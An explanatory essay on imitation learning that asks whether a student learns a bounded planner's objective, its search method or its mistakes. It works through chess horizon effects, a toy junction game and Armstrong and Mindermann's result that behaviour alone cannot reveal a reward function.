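# What an imitator of a planner learns: its objective, its search method or its mistakes

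## What is there to copy in a bounded planner?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of another agent doing it. The demonstrator may be a human driver, a doctor choosing treatments, or another program. Often it is a planner, a program that picks each move by working out where the available moves would lead. Planners tend to be slow and use a lot of memory, while a trained network produces an output in a fixed time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count this among the main reasons for training a network to imitate an algorithm.

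Actual planners are bounded, meaning they lack the time to follow every possible course of events to its end. They stop partway and judge the rest by rules of thumb, so their moves reflect their objective, their search method and their mistakes. The student, the model that learns to imitate the planner, receives only the moves. It could learn any of the three, and it can play much like the planner without representing the planner's objective.

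### States, rewards and planners

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state s is a full description of the situation, such as a chess position and whose turn it is. An action a is a choice available in that state. A transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state; in chess it must account for the opponent's reply. A reward function R assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers being better. For chess, the natural choice is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy π gives an action for each state, π(s) = a, or a probability for each action in that state.

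Between the reward function and the policy, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, place a third object, the planner p. It is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

π = p(R)

The planner p contains all of the agent's competence and all of its biases. The reward function R defines only what counts as success. Applying the same p to another reward function gives another policy, and two planners can produce very different results from the same R.

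### A search with a horizon

Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, one ply being a single move by one side. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, writes the standard depth-limited search as a short function that calls itself. Stripped of its refinements, it works like this for a position and a depth D:

1. If D is zero, or no legal move exists, score the position with an evaluation function and return the score.
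2. Otherwise list the legal moves.
3. For each one, make the move on an internal board, run the same function on the new position with depth D − 1, flip the sign of the result (what is good for the opponent is bad for the mover), and take the move back.
4. Return the best score found. At the top level, play the move that earned it.

Suppose a two-ply search compares moves A and B. After A, the opponent can reach a position worth +3 or −5 to the planner; after B, one worth +1 or 0. The opponent will pick the lower value, so A scores −5, B scores 0, and the planner plays B.

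An average chess position offers about 35 moves, so a search D plies deep ends in about 35 to the power D positions, which is roughly 43,000 at three plies and 1.8 billion at six. Programs can skip branches that provably cannot change the answer (alpha-beta pruning), but even then no program can search all of chess, so an evaluation function has to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. In Marsland's account, it adds up the material on each side and then smaller terms for mobility, pawn structure and king safety. This scoring rule is a heuristic and belongs to p, because the objective is to win the game and a piece count is only a quick guess at who will. Changing R usually means changing the heuristic too, so p and R are harder to separate in practice than in the notation.

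Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spreads its computation less evenly. It builds a tree from the current position over many rounds. In each round it follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well or have had few visits, and adds a new position at the end. It estimates the value of that position with a quick play-out of the game or a trained network, then uses the estimate to update the average for every position along the path. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most visits. Because the number of rounds is limited, a strong move that looks weak at first may get too few visits for its strength to show.

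A depth cut-off produces a characteristic mistake, which Berliner (1974) examined in *Chess as Problem Solving* as the horizon effect, using a position that a three-ply program gets badly wrong. White has a bishop near the left edge of the board, hemmed in by black pawns, and will lose it whatever happens. Suppose the program first considers retreating the bishop one square. Black advances a pawn to attack it again and White makes some other move, which uses up the three plies. Programs of the period then ran a quiescence search, a short extra search over captures only, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange means very little. This search finds that a pawn can take the bishop, so the program scores the retreat as losing a piece.

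Next the program searches a line in which White pushes a central pawn to a square where Black can take it. (If Black takes the bishop instead, the pushed pawn takes a knight.) Black captures the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which again uses up three plies. The pawn advance that dooms the bishop now falls on the fourth ply, and the quiescence search does not examine it because it captures nothing. The final position is therefore scored as one pawn down with the bishop safe, and the program gives up the pawn because it is worth less than the bishop. One turn later the bishop is in the same trouble, and the program gives a rook for a bishop to delay the capture again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. He also described the reverse case, in which a program uses an advantage too early because the better way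 of using it lies past the horizon.

A planner that searches deeper can still make this mistake, but about events further ahead. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) give an eight-ply example. Black's bishop is trapped, and White's rook needs eight plies to capture it. Black might save the game by trading the bishop for pawns. A program that searches exactly eight plies will probably advance a pawn with check instead, because White's forced reply delays the capture beyond the search depth.

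Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting evaluation errors unpredictable, and the scoring rule alone is indeed not enough to predict how far off a particular score will be. But someone who also knows the search depth and the position can often work out the blunder in advance, and players did. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article, shows how to save a lost ending against a popular chess computer of that year. White could take a stranded knight but instead moves the king one square away, so that the loss of the knight falls within the machine's search. The machine gives up two pawns, one after the other, to push that loss back out of its search, and losing the second pawn costs it the win. Such a blunder is systematic because it recurs whenever the same kind of position does, unlike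 a slip that varies from game to game.

### What counts as an error

Let p_opt be a perfect planner, which returns the best possible policy for any R. The bounded planner makes an error in state s when p(R) chooses a worse action there, as measured by R, than p_opt(R) does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss as regret, which is the expected return from s under the best policy minus the expected return from s under the agent's policy.

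Both halves of the comparison use the same R. Pushing the pawn is an error if the player is trying to win, but a good move if the player is trying to shed pawns. Labelling errors in a record of play therefore requires some prior idea of the objective, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the objective cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Errors in this sense come from the algorithm and its limits. The chess program's blunder of sacrificing a pawn when a bishop gets trapped results from the combination of its depth limit, captures-only extension and piece count, and no instruction calls for it. A student can reproduce the blunder without rebuilding any of those parts. If the record contains enough positions in which a trapped bishop occurs with a pawn sacrifice, the student can learn the association directly, much as an image classifier can learn to associate cows with grass.

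### Two ways to learn from a demonstrator

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs of a state s_i and the action a_i that the planner took in it. The student is a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and training adjusts them to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

For each pair, the sum adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the planner's choice. In the bishop position, the recorded choice is the pawn push. A student that gives the push a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a student that has worked out a sounder move and gives the push only 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula includes neither R nor the search, so it counts the planner's blunders as correct answers.

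In plain cloning, the data also omit how close the rejected moves came to being chosen. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast imitation, where the student receives only the chosen action, such as "turn right", with knowledge distillation, where it would receive the teacher's probability for each action, such as 80 per cent right and 20 per cent left. The cloned student also has trouble when a small deviation takes it to a state the record does not cover, because its next deviation is likely to be larger. The mismatch between the recorded states and those the student reaches is called covariate shift, and the resulting build-up of deviations is called compounding errors.

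Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn R instead. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. The method looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning or planning to find a policy that scores well on it. That policy may outperform the demonstrator, and the reward function can still be useful in an environment where the demonstrated moves no longer work.

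Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about the planner, p. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, early methods sought the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. Many later methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that the demonstrator picks each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This assumption handles occasional slips well but consistent mistakes badly, because if a player keeps giving away pawns, the simplest explanation under such a model is that the player wants to give them away.

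### Searching now or having learned the answer

How a student chooses a move in a new position is a separate matter from how it was taught. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of producing an answer. A direct optimiser examines the options when it has to choose and picks the one that scores best, as a tree search does. An amortised optimiser applies a function it learned earlier from a dataset of situations and their solutions. To play chess well, a direct optimiser needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortised optimiser has to see millions of games first but then needs little computation for each move. It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all the answers it later gives.

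A reader who disliked the equations in Millidge's post proposed two simpler ones. Given an input x, a direct optimiser returns the output y with the lowest loss L(y) among those it can consider. An amortised optimiser returns f_φ(x), where φ was trained beforehand to make the average loss over a dataset small.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised optimiser finds the best prediction of the solutions in its dataset. When a bounded planner produced the dataset, those solutions include the thrown-away pawns, so spending more computation on fitting them brings the student closer to the planner's play but not necessarily to good play.

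Many strong systems combine learned networks with search. AlphaGo, the Go program, and EfficientZero, a later game-playing system, use networks to suggest moves and estimate the value of positions, and run a tree search guided by those suggestions and estimates.

A cloned student is amortised by construction, but this doesn't settle what its network computes internally. Millidge suggests in a postscript that the best way to predict the answers to some problems may be to solve them, so training could build a direct optimiser inside the learned function. Millidge thinks a powerful one is unlikely in current networks, because a single pass from input to output has a fixed length and lacks the loops and branches that tree search uses. One commenter found this too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, that the space of feed-forward networks is very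 large, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest that something close to search happens within a single pass. Another replied that training at such a scale could equally produce heuristics that add up to goal-directed behaviour without search. A third noted that language models feed their own output back in as input, which gives them a kind of loop.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, since skilled play does not establish how the player arrived at it. Settling the matter requires looking inside the network, as Jenner and colleagues did in 2024 with a chess network that chooses its moves without an external search. They used tactical puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts that they replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time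 with values from a corrupted input. Replacing the values for squares where later moves of the winning line would land had outsized effects on the output. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer lines and alternative moves. The commenter's objection therefore has some support, though look-ahead in puzzles picked to call for it is much less than a full tree search.

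### Three kinds of copy

A student that copies the objective pursues R with its own planner, q, which may be better or worse than p. Its policy is q(R). If q looks further ahead than p, the student leaves the central pawn where it is.

A student that copies the algorithm learns p, including the depth limit and the captures-only extension. If it runs p on a different reward function R′, it will play p(R′), pursuing a new objective with the same search horizon. A student that learned both p and R would be a second copy of the planner.

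A student that copies the planner's errors has learned neither its objective nor its search method. It pushes the pawn without searching, because the planner pushed pawns in similar positions in the record. It may well learn many of the planner's good moves the same way. This kind of learning is named for the errors because its clearest sign is a student repeating a wrong move that nothing inside it would produce independently.

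Real students may mix all three. Millidge reads the cognitive science as showing that people do something similar, acting from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is overloaded, and planning when the task is new and they have the energy. A chess student could memorize replies to common openings, look two moves ahead when pieces are under attack, and still push a pawn whenever a bishop is shut in.

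## How does each kind of copy behave when conditions change?

Chess is too complex to show exactly where the three kinds of copy behave differently, so a much smaller game is a better example. The game and its numbers are invented.

A player stands at a junction. Going left gives 3 points at once and ends the game. Going right leads into a corridor where one cell holds a 10-point prize, and reaching the prize ends the game. The planner tries to get the largest total, but it looks only two steps ahead and counts anything beyond that as zero. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on kinds of agent, calls an agent with a fixed look-ahead a finite-horizon planner.

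Let k be the number of steps to the 10, counting the move right as the first. When k is 2, the planner compares 10 with 3 and goes right. When k is 3, its two steps end in an empty cell, so it compares 0 with 3 and goes left. This is a mistake by its own objective because it loses 7 points, and the planner makes it every time. The training record contains only these two kinds of case.

Now take three students:

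- The copy of the objective also wants the largest total, but it looks four steps ahead.
- The copy of the algorithm looks two steps ahead, counts the unseen as zero, and accepts any scoring rule. During training it uses the planner's own.
- The copy of the errors does no looking ahead. It goes right only if the 10 is at most two cells away on the map.

Every step in the training record covers one cell, so a position k steps away is always k cells away. A rule about steps and a rule about cells therefore fit the record equally well, however many games it contains.

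A published example comes close to this game. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that walks to a blue star when it has no alternative and prefers an orange star when both are available. When finding the orange star takes a harder search, the agent settles for the blue one. No reward function would make an optimal agent produce all three routes, but an agent with a short look-ahead produces them naturally. Jacob and colleagues therefore give the policy two separate inputs, a reward function R and a computational budget β, and go on to infer both from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, also treat limited computation as a short horizon, and their planner takes a model of the world, w, alongside the reward. Put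 together, the planner of the previous section becomes

π = p(w, R, β)

and each of the three inputs is something an experimenter can change while leaving the others alone.

### Four changes

The table shows each player's move in the two training cases and in four new ones. A door changes w in case (a), and a trap changes it in case (b). Case (c) changes R, and case (d) changes β.

| Case | Planner | Copy of the objective | Copy of the algorithm | Copy of the errors |
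|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the 10 is two steps away | right | right | right | right |
| Training: the 10 is three steps away | left | right | left | left |
| (a) The 10 is three cells away, but a door makes it two steps | right | right | right | left |
| (b) The 10 is two steps away, then a forced loss of 20 | right | left | right | right |
| (c) The 10 is two steps away, and the smaller total is now better | left | right | left | right |
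| (d) The 10 is three steps away, and three steps of search are allowed | right | right | right | left |

In (a), a door leads from the first cell of the corridor straight to the third, where the 10 lies. Any agent that searches through the actual moves finds the 10 on the second step. The copy that learned the planner's errors counts the distance to the 10 as three cells and goes left, although the planner itself would have gone right.

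Psychologists have long run this kind of test on animals. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) recasts Edward Tolman's maze experiments as small grid worlds. In the detour task, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward, a barrier then closes that path, and the experimenter checks whether the agent switches immediately to the next-shortest one. An agent that plans from a model of the maze can switch as soon as it learns of the barrier, while one that has stored only the long-run value of each location has to relearn those values by walking the new routes. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* notes that storing answers saves search but causes errors when distant consequences or goals change.

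The entries for the planner and the copy of the algorithm in (a) depend on the planner planning the same way after the door appears, which it does here by construction. Shah and colleagues have to assume this for human demonstrators. They call it a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different tasks.

**A trap beyond the horizon.** In (b), the game continues for one step after the prize, and that step loses 20 points, so the right-hand path is worth −10 in total. The planner takes that path because its search ends at the 10, much as the chess program's search in the previous section ended one ply before the loss of its bishop. The copy of the algorithm takes it for the same reason. The copy of the errors takes it because the map shows a 10 two cells away. Only the copy of the objective takes the 3.

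The result depends heavily on how far away the trap is. If the loss came on the fifth step, the copy of the objective would also go right, even though its objective is intact. The test therefore measures both a student's objective and how far ahead it searches.

In (c), the experimenter announces a new scoring rule under which the smaller total is better. The planner compares 10 with 3 and takes the 3, and so does the copy of the algorithm. The copy of the objective still seeks points. The copy of the errors doesn't take the scoring rule as an input, so the change doesn't affect it.

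*World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robot decision-making, contains a theorem that compares a learner that plans with a model to one that imitates, across many tasks with different rewards. The planner's only advantage is that it can score any task's reward at planning time, and the result holds even if the imitator knows exactly how actions change the world. Similarly, in the game, the copy of the algorithm goes left only because someone has told it the new rule. Imitation does better when there are few tasks and the state space is large, and the theorem doesn't show that planning does better when both learners see the same observations.

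If the 10 is moved to three steps away under the new rule, the planner would see 3 on the left and nothing on the right. Nothing is now the better score, so it would go right and collect the 10 it was trying to avoid. The copy of the algorithm would do the same. Neither made this mistake in training, where every error was a move to the left; it results from combining the old limit with the new objective. The copy of the objective would also go right, but because its objective favors the 10, so this case is informative only about a student that has already gone left in (c).

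In (d), the search depth increases to three steps for the planner and the copy of the algorithm, and both stop making the mistake from training. The copy of the objective could already search that far. The copy of the errors still goes left because it has no search to extend.

*Universal Planning Networks* (2018) uses demonstrations to train a network with a built-in planning procedure. On a reaching task, the network succeeds more often with 160 planning steps at test time than with 40, and with 160 it matches the expert. The extra steps help less as the number of demonstrations grows. The result shows that more search can help a planner trained by imitation, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary cloned network would develop a planning loop on its own, because the designers built this one in.

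### What imitation training rewards

Suppose that the planner's mistakes make up 10 per cent of the training record. The copy of the objective goes right every time, so it predicts 90 per cent of the moves. Behavioral cloning counts the other 10 per cent as errors, even though the copy's moves there are better than the planner's. The other two copies predict every move, but they average 9.3 points a game, the same as the planner, while the copy of the objective averages 10.

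The log loss from the previous section puts a size on the penalty. A four-step search sees 10 against 3 in both kinds of case, so a student that decides by those totals alone must give the same probability q to going right in each. Its average loss per move is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it equals about 0.33. A more confident student with q = 0.99 does worse, at 0.47. A student that goes right when k is 2 and left when k is 3 can bring its loss close to zero. Over a thousand moves the difference comes to about 325, and one extra fact about the planner (it stops after two steps) removes it. Training that keeps reducing this loss will therefore move away from a pure copy of the objective and towards a student that has also learned the limit, or learned a cue that does the same job.

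The pure copy still fails to match the planner if the mistakes are treated as random slips. Under noisy rationality, the probability of going right depends on how much more going right is worth, which is 7 points in both training cases. The noise can be set so that the student goes right 90 per cent of the time, but it will do so in both cases, while the planner always goes right in one and never in the other. Jacob and colleagues object to such models in general because they base the probability of an action on its true value and ignore how much search it takes to discover that value.

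The argument requires that the student can see how far away the 10 is. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains navigation models to search for objects within a budget, shows that if the expert uses information the student lacks, the best unrestricted student under this loss reproduces the expert's actions averaged over the missing information. In the game, a student that cannot see the prize would choose at random, going right nine times out of ten. Its loss would be the same 0.33, and knowing the planner's limit would not reduce it. *Racing the Clock* adds that such an average need not be a coherent search strategy, and in this game it isn't.

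Data from people point the same way, with a complication. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted models to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future, predicted the next action correctly 54.9 per cent of the time on the road and 62.9 per cent on the highway. The new method kept a single reward function but mixed several planners with different horizons, weighting them by the situation. It reached 64.7 and 71.8 per cent. A model with one fixed horizon fell in between, at 61.0 and 65.4 per cent, so part of the gain came from letting foresight vary. (These planners use a learned estimate for what lies beyond the horizon, which makes their limit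 softer than counting the unseen as zero.)

Plain behavioral cloning, which uses no reward function, was the best predictor on the road, at 68.9 per cent. On the highway it reached 79.4 per cent, and a simple heuristic based on the time left before a collision did equally well. Predicting people's next move evidently doesn't require a model of what they want and how far they look ahead. When the models drove the simulated car themselves, however, the cloned model's rates of clearing the road differed from the participants' by 14.1 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 for the model with limited foresight. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that, because of covariate shift, a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running.

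*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an imitator cannot outperform its demonstrator without a reward or some other correcting signal. In the game, that limit is 9.3 points.

An imitator is more likely to learn a planner's objective without its mistakes when those mistakes are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, where the student learns from rewards rather than from a demonstrator. In its main example, a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same route in most mazes. A maze is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing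 mazes in training, and suppose that training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible average, on a scale where each maze is worth at most 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that training accepts pursues the wrong goal optimally after deployment. This is possible because a policy that fails completely in a fraction α of the mazes loses at most α on average, which is within the tolerance. The theorem does not establish that training will find such a policy.

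The copy of the objective would pass in a training run that stops at 90 per cent of moves predicted, but not in one that requires 95 per cent. A small record can also miss the planner's mistakes. If mistakes made up 1 per cent of the planner's moves, a record of 100 moves would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a copy without the mistakes would then fit perfectly. The training record contains no case that distinguishes steps from cells, so even a perfect score can't show which of the two the imitator learned.

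### A student with the objective and the limit

A fourth student looks two steps ahead for the largest total. It predicts every move in the training record and matches the planner's choices about the door and the trap. If both get a third step of search, it also matches the planner in (d). The two make identical moves as long as the scoring rule stays the same and they search equally far, because they compute the same thing.

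If the student searches four steps while the planner still searches two, the student goes right when the 10 is three steps away and left at the trap. The planner does the opposite in both cases. The student becomes the copy of the objective without further training, because only the search limit had prevented those moves. Its average on the training cases rises from 9.3 to 10. Extra search has no effect on the copy of the errors, although it had the same perfect imitation score.

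Paul Christiano, in a post on inferring what people want, explains why separating the limit from the objective matters. A perfectly accurate model of a person, he writes, leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system needs a model of the person's mistakes, which specifies what to discard from the observed behaviour and, by implication, what to keep. In the game, that model is a single number, and raising it from two to four removes the mistake without changing the preference for larger totals. Christiano doubts that such a simple model exists for people, whose decisions he describes as the product of many interacting processes. He expects a model of how they fall short of rationality to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of their behaviour.

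How this fourth student responds to the new scoring rule in (c) depends on whether training has fixed its objective. If it has, the student goes right because it still seeks points. If the student can take a new rule as input, it goes left, and its behavior in the game is then indistinguishable from the planner's.

### Why one test is not enough

Of the three original students, only the copy of the errors goes left in (a) and (d), only the copy of the objective goes left in (b), and only the copy of the algorithm goes left in (c). Any two tests therefore separate these three, except (a) with (d), which have identical rows. The fourth student, with its objective fixed, goes right in all four tests, so (b) and (c) alone cannot separate it from the copy of the errors. Their imitation scores don't separate them either, since both are perfect. Separating all four students takes (b), (c) and at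 least one of (a) and (d).

The table leaves out ambiguities that arise with real students. The copy of the errors might have learned to count steps through doors instead of cells on the map, in which case it passes (a) and only (d) exposes it. A student may also really search two steps ahead but be unable to search a third because that depth is fixed in its weights. It then goes left in (d) and looks like a copy of the errors. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), which argues for testing AI agents as behavioural scientists test animals, repeats the ethologist Frans de Waal's warning that failing to detect an ability does not show that it is absent.

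A student can also pass (c) without searching. Russek and colleagues study learners that store, for each location, how often they expect to visit every other location afterwards. The location's value is the sum of those expected visits, each multiplied by the reward at the place visited. When the rewards change, the learner can recalculate the values and pick the right move immediately, so in the game it would go left under the new rule. When a door opens, its stored expectations are out of date, so it fails (a). Passing (c) and failing (a) would together point to stored predictions of this kind, but neither result would be enough alone.

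*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows that a test many laboratories use to detect planning in people can give a false positive. The subject chooses A or B, each of which usually leads to its own second stage and occasionally to the other's, and may then receive a reward. After a reward that followed an unusual transition, a planner tends to switch its first choice, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage. A simple learner repeats its rewarded first choice. Akam and colleagues simulated a third agent that learns fixed responses, such as choosing A whenever the last reward came at the second stage that A usually leads to. The usual analyses classify this agent as a planner, although it doesn't plan. Total winnings don't reveal planning either, since in the original version of the test the planner won on 55.7 per cent of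 trials and the simple learner on 55.8 per cent.

Cherep and colleagues collect similar cases from robotics. In one, a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors is competitive with learned walking policies on standard benchmarks. Sensor noise sharply degrades the learned policies but does not affect the oscillator.

Russek and colleagues stress that success on the first attempt, before any feedback, separates planning from stored values, since almost any learner will find the door eventually. Experiments on animals also guard against a change simply putting the subject off. In the classic version, which Akam and colleagues describe, a rat learns to press two levers for two flavours of food, and the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. A rat that had only become less willing to press levers would neglect both, while one that knows which lever produces which food avoids only the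 lever for the flavour paired with illness. The equivalent for the game is to run (c) again with the prizes swapped, so that the smaller total is on the right. A student that goes left whenever the instructions look unfamiliar will pass the original version and fail this one.

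## Can the planner's moves alone reveal its objective?

The tests in the previous section depend on an experimenter who can announce a new scoring rule or allow an extra step of search. Someone who only watches the planner can do neither. But suppose this observer knows the planner's move in every possible state, and so can predict it perfectly. Watching more games would then add no information. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this knowledge and ask whether it is enough to recover the planner p and the reward function R behind the policy π.

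The planner's moves alone cannot reveal its objective, because they rule out no reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best policy nor the order of preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the theorem comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and watching the agent in more environments may not remove it.

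### Four wrong explanations of a two-state policy

The junction game is small enough to check this by hand. We consider only the two training cases, "near", where the 10 is two steps away, and "far", where it is three steps away. We count the walk down the corridor as part of going right. The policy is π(near) = right and π(far) = left. The true explanation is that the planner looks two steps ahead for the largest total.

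Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations from π itself, which they call degenerate:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0).** The planner p_π returns π for any reward. Given zero everywhere, it goes right in near and left in far, as it would for any other reward.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done, (p_g, R_π).** R_π pays 1 for the move that π makes and 0 for any other, and p_g takes whichever action pays most immediately. In near, right pays 1 and left pays 0, so it goes right. In far, left pays 1 and right pays 0, so it goes left.
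- **The mirror image, (−p_g, −R_π).** The move that π makes now pays −1 and any other pays 0, while the planner picks the lowest payment. It goes right in near and left in far, and each time it makes the choice it likes least.

The mirror trick works on any explanation, including the true one. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In the game, −p(−R) is an agent that dislikes points, looks two steps ahead and picks the result it likes least. It chooses −10 over −3 in near, and −3 over 0 in far.

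All five explanations predict the same moves, but they lead to very different results if someone tries to improve on the original planner by giving the inferred reward to a flawless one. The averages below use the training mix of nine near cases to one far case.

| Explanation of the moves | Flawless play in near | Flawless play in far | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step search for points (true) | right | right | 10 |
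| Indifferent planner, zero reward | either | either | 3 to 10 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | right | left | 9.3 |
| Mirror image, −R_π | left | right | 3.7 |
| Two-step search for the worst result, −R | left | left | 3 |

A general bound on this risk comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Armstrong and Mindermann carry it over, treating the planner's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best behaviour. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of policy π under reward R, from a given starting state. Then for any policy π,

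max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the observer decides to do, some reward function makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite, since a policy that does well on one does badly on the other. With a single choice between two actions worth between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin keeps the regret to 1 at most, and no other policy can guarantee less. The bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, so the regret that the observer cannot rule out may be much larger than the regret that is likely.

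### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as a scientist normally would, doesn't rule out the degenerate ones, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

Take the simplest pair (p, R) that explains the moves. Running p on R produces π. A few more lines of code wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero, and the result is the indifferent pair. If the extra code has length c, then

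K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The greedy pair and its mirror image need similarly short additions, because choosing the action with the highest reward takes only a loop over the actions. All three pairs are therefore at most c more complex than the simplest explanation. The same reasoning shows that (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly equal complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

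The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the wrapping steps add at most a small c, but how small c must be is a matter of judgement, and defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

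Given that assumption, the steps so far are proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for the claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they label it a conjecture about humans. A correct account of a person would have to give the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, though cultures disagree about this and a person can change their mind about it. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure that does all this.

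These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture holds only if it is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The two could be equally complex if the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour is to simulate their planning. That seems likely for a chess program, since the shortest description of all its moves is probably the program itself. The indifferent pair would then be that program plus a wrapper, and slightly longer. Under a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But a gap that small can vanish or reverse in another reasonable programming language, so it is a weak basis for inferring the program's objective.

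Even finding the right program does not settle what its objective is. A depth-limited chess program, for example, contains a search and a piece count. Treating the search as the planner p and the piece count as the objective R explains its moves exactly, but it describes an agent whose objective is material a few plies from now. With a deeper search, that agent would capture pieces when it could give checkmate.

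Two obvious repairs also fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as π does. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that ignores its reward in some states and is greedy in the rest.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can separate two theories that make identical predictions, and that the choice between them makes no practical difference. But a reward function has uses besides prediction, and the last column of the table shows the harm a wrong one can do.

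### A complete table of behaviour

Christiano states the difficulty without theorems, in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He calls it easy because it removes every practical obstacle by giving the observer unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, a problem Christiano considers wide open.

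The table lists actions but does not mark which are mistakes. In the junction game, two plausible agents would act identically. One wants the largest total but cannot see past two steps, while the other can see further but does not care what happens after two steps. Both go left in far, use the door and walk into the trap, so changing the corridor's layout cannot distinguish them. Telling the first agent about the third step would help it, but the second would still not care about that step.

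Both models are already exact, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy, as is normally done in machine learning. That standard is adequate if the aim is only to mimic a person, but Christiano notes that it gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of the person's decisions from the bad.

He accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks these conditions probably don't hold for designing a city or running a company.

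### What the observer can add

All the replies to the theorem add information beyond the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann add normative assumptions, which concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. For a chess program, the main assumption is that its objective is to win, and it comes from knowing why people write chess programs.

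Another reply is to use tasks where the reward is known. The observer then sees both the planner's input and its output, so it can learn p and use it to infer R on other tasks. Shah and colleagues tried this with learned planners. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related case from professional tennis. Because a server almost certainly wants to win the game, researchers could take the reward as given and infer what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve. To infer R on tasks where it is unknown, the observer must also assume that the planner is the same there.

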